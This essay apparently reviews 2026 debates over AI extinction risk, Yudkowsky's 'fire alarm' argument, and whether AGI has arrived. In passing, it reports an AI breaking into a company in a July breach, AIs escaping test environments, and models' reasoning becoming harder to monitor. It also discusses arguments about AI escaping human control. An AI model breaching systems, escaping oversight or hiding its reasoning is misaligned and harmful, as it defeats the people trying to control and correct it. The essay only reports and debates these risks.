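Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting perplexity would encourage companies to improve their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Altman had made a similar criticism of the pause letter's limit on training runs.

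### People who were not convinced

In an essay for the New York Times in September, the computer scientist Cal Newport traced the fear of extinction to Yudkowsky and a circle of eccentrics, and advised readers to disregard their ideas. The psychologist Steven Pinker agreed, writing that talk of doom distracts from immediate threats such as bioterrorism, cyberattacks and damage to the institutions that people rely on for the truth. The writer Andy Masley replied that only a few years earlier, people had dismissed bioterrorism and cyberattacks as far-fetched distractions from immediate threats. Another critic, Gavin Leech, said that talking about extinction slightly increases people's concern about immediate harms. Newport's account of the idea's origins also does not show that it is false.

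Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, denied that any takeoff was coming. In *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)* (Bryson, 2026), she listed the American elections, war, unsustainable growth and extreme inequality as the real risks of the next six months. She suggested that superintelligence, if the word means anything, has been under way for the 10,000 years that people have had writing. The risks she listed also deserve attention, but her list does not contradict Coxon's forecast, which ran to the end of 2027.

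Kaveh, a physicist, made a more detailed objection in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). Kaveh granted that machines might surpass people and have goals that people do not want, but thought that stories of extinction cover the physical steps too quickly. Kaveh argued that building a machine civilisation means moving enormous amounts of material around the world, that a worldwide attack would be very hard to prepare in secret, and that the physical world does not work like chess, where the stronger player can be expected to win even if nobody can say how. This is a stronger reason to doubt that everyone will be dead by 2030 than to doubt Christiano's forecast, because an AI could escape human control long before it could do without people. Kaveh said the essay was not an argument against understanding AI better before developing it much further.

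Other critics still thought the warnings were advertising. Wennerberg quotes Paris Marx, a left-wing technology critic, who called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products sound powerful. Wennerberg was undecided about the danger, but believed the researchers were sincere and communicated badly. Hubinger had mentioned a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction as if it were a curious fact about his employer. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, had qualified a 20 percent risk of disaster within a year so carefully that it was easy to miss. Both may have been trying not to sound frightened, as Yudkowsky would expect, but researchers also hedge when they are unsure.

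Claim 3, that experts will disagree to the end and heads of research groups will keep writing against the fear of catastrophe, has therefore held up so far. Zuckerberg published a hopeful essay about superintelligence in the Wall Street Journal that summer. According to Mowshowitz, Zuckerberg argued that open access to AI makes people safer and that the main danger is a concentration of power. But unlike in 2023, the chief scientist of his company had signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI down.

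### Had the fire alarm rung?

Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly review of AI news, subtitled his first issue after the breach "Hearing The Fire Alarm". He later wrote of "high level fire alarms and staggering incompetence across the board, without much coordination". He was using "fire alarm" to mean very strong evidence of danger, which Yudkowsky would have called smoke. If the phrase meant a signal that gets people to act together, his statement would contradict itself. In the same issue, Mowshowitz predicted that people would probably not react seriously until AI had hurt somebody or caused a catastrophe.

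In December 2024, in a remark that Mowshowitz reprints, Yudkowsky predicted how people would respond to this sort of incident. He said the first reports of an AI trying to escape would come with special circumstances that let people ignore them, and that by the second time people would be used to ignoring them. The second prediction was too pessimistic, since the July breach led to a mass letter, bills in Congress and questions from dozens of members. But some people responded as he expected. In September, the commentator Richard Hanania asked why AI's security incidents never involved killing anyone or stealing a billion dollars. Yudkowsky answered that a year earlier the same people had asked why AI never broke out of its test environments.

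Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a post of the same title that reviewed the year. They complained that at the end of July OpenAI had disclosed only part of the truth, and that the public learned in August that things were much worse. They also listed successes, including praise from people as different as Bannon and Bengio, and a congressman holding up the book in the House. They introduced the post as a celebration of "still being alive and fighting" and gave away a thousand copies of the book, which suggests that they thought public opinion could still change.

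Harlan Stewart, who favours a pause, had asked people who had said they would support one after a warning shot what they were still waiting for, now that an AI had broken into a company worth $5 billion. His question is much like Yudkowsky's 2017 challenge to people who wanted to wait. "After somebody is hurt" is a coherent answer, but as Stewart pointed out, the sign has to come before it is too late.

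### The three conditions for belief

In 2017 Yudkowsky expected that leading scientists would not believe AGI was imminent until they could see how to build it, found their own work easy and thought AI seemed magical. By late 2026 many leading researchers believed AGI was close, so these conditions can be compared with what persuaded them.

The first condition was partly true, in a form he had not described. Researchers expected AI to work out what they did not yet know about building AGI. In June, Nolan reports, Anthropic said that Claude was writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase. By November, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #193*, the company was warning in its filing to sell shares that progress might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, took the evaluation group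 METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic as substantial evidence that superintelligence was less than two years away. A scientist who can see that AI is automating research has a reason to expect AGI without knowing which insight is still missing.

Whether the second condition held depended on the kind of work. Ruben Bloom, who had taken part in a METR study that found AI did little to speed up programmers, later reported working 10 to 50 times faster on some projects. But Pachocki warned that alignment was falling behind capability and that models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. AI's ability to do the coding weakens Yudkowsky's argument that frontier work always feels hard for programming, but not for making AI safe.

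Many researchers would say that the third condition had been met, at least in mathematics. Altman said OpenAI was close to creating "a genie that can grant any wish". But people who used the same models every day complained of baffling lapses of judgement on moderately complex projects. Yudkowsky had expected that an AI able to impress its makers this much would probably already be an AGI.

### Has AGI arrived?

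Some informed people said that artificial general intelligence had already arrived. In a February 2026 comment in Nature, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued that current language models were generally intelligent by reasonable standards, including Alan Turing's. They thought a machine did not have to be good at everything, since no individual person is. According to Mowshowitz, Altman and Elon Musk each said in July that humanity was already in the singularity, a word for runaway progress driven by machine intelligence.

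Most forecasters still put the important threshold in the future. Jurkovic's title puts AGI about a year away. Wennerberg reports that the AI Futures Project expected that in 2027 an AI would be able to match the staff of an AI laboratory. Christiano thought in September that fully automating AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. Mowshowitz (2026) thought in *AI #195* that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year.

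The two sides mostly agree about what the models can do but disagree about whether "general" means competent across most subjects or able to replace a skilled worker over a long project. AGI had probably arrived by the end of 2026 under the first definition, but it had not under the second.

The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill defined superintelligence partly as AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, and at least one sympathetic reader thought that the best models on sale in September already did. Depending on its standard for matching people, a court could find that the bill banned existing products or only systems that nobody had yet built.
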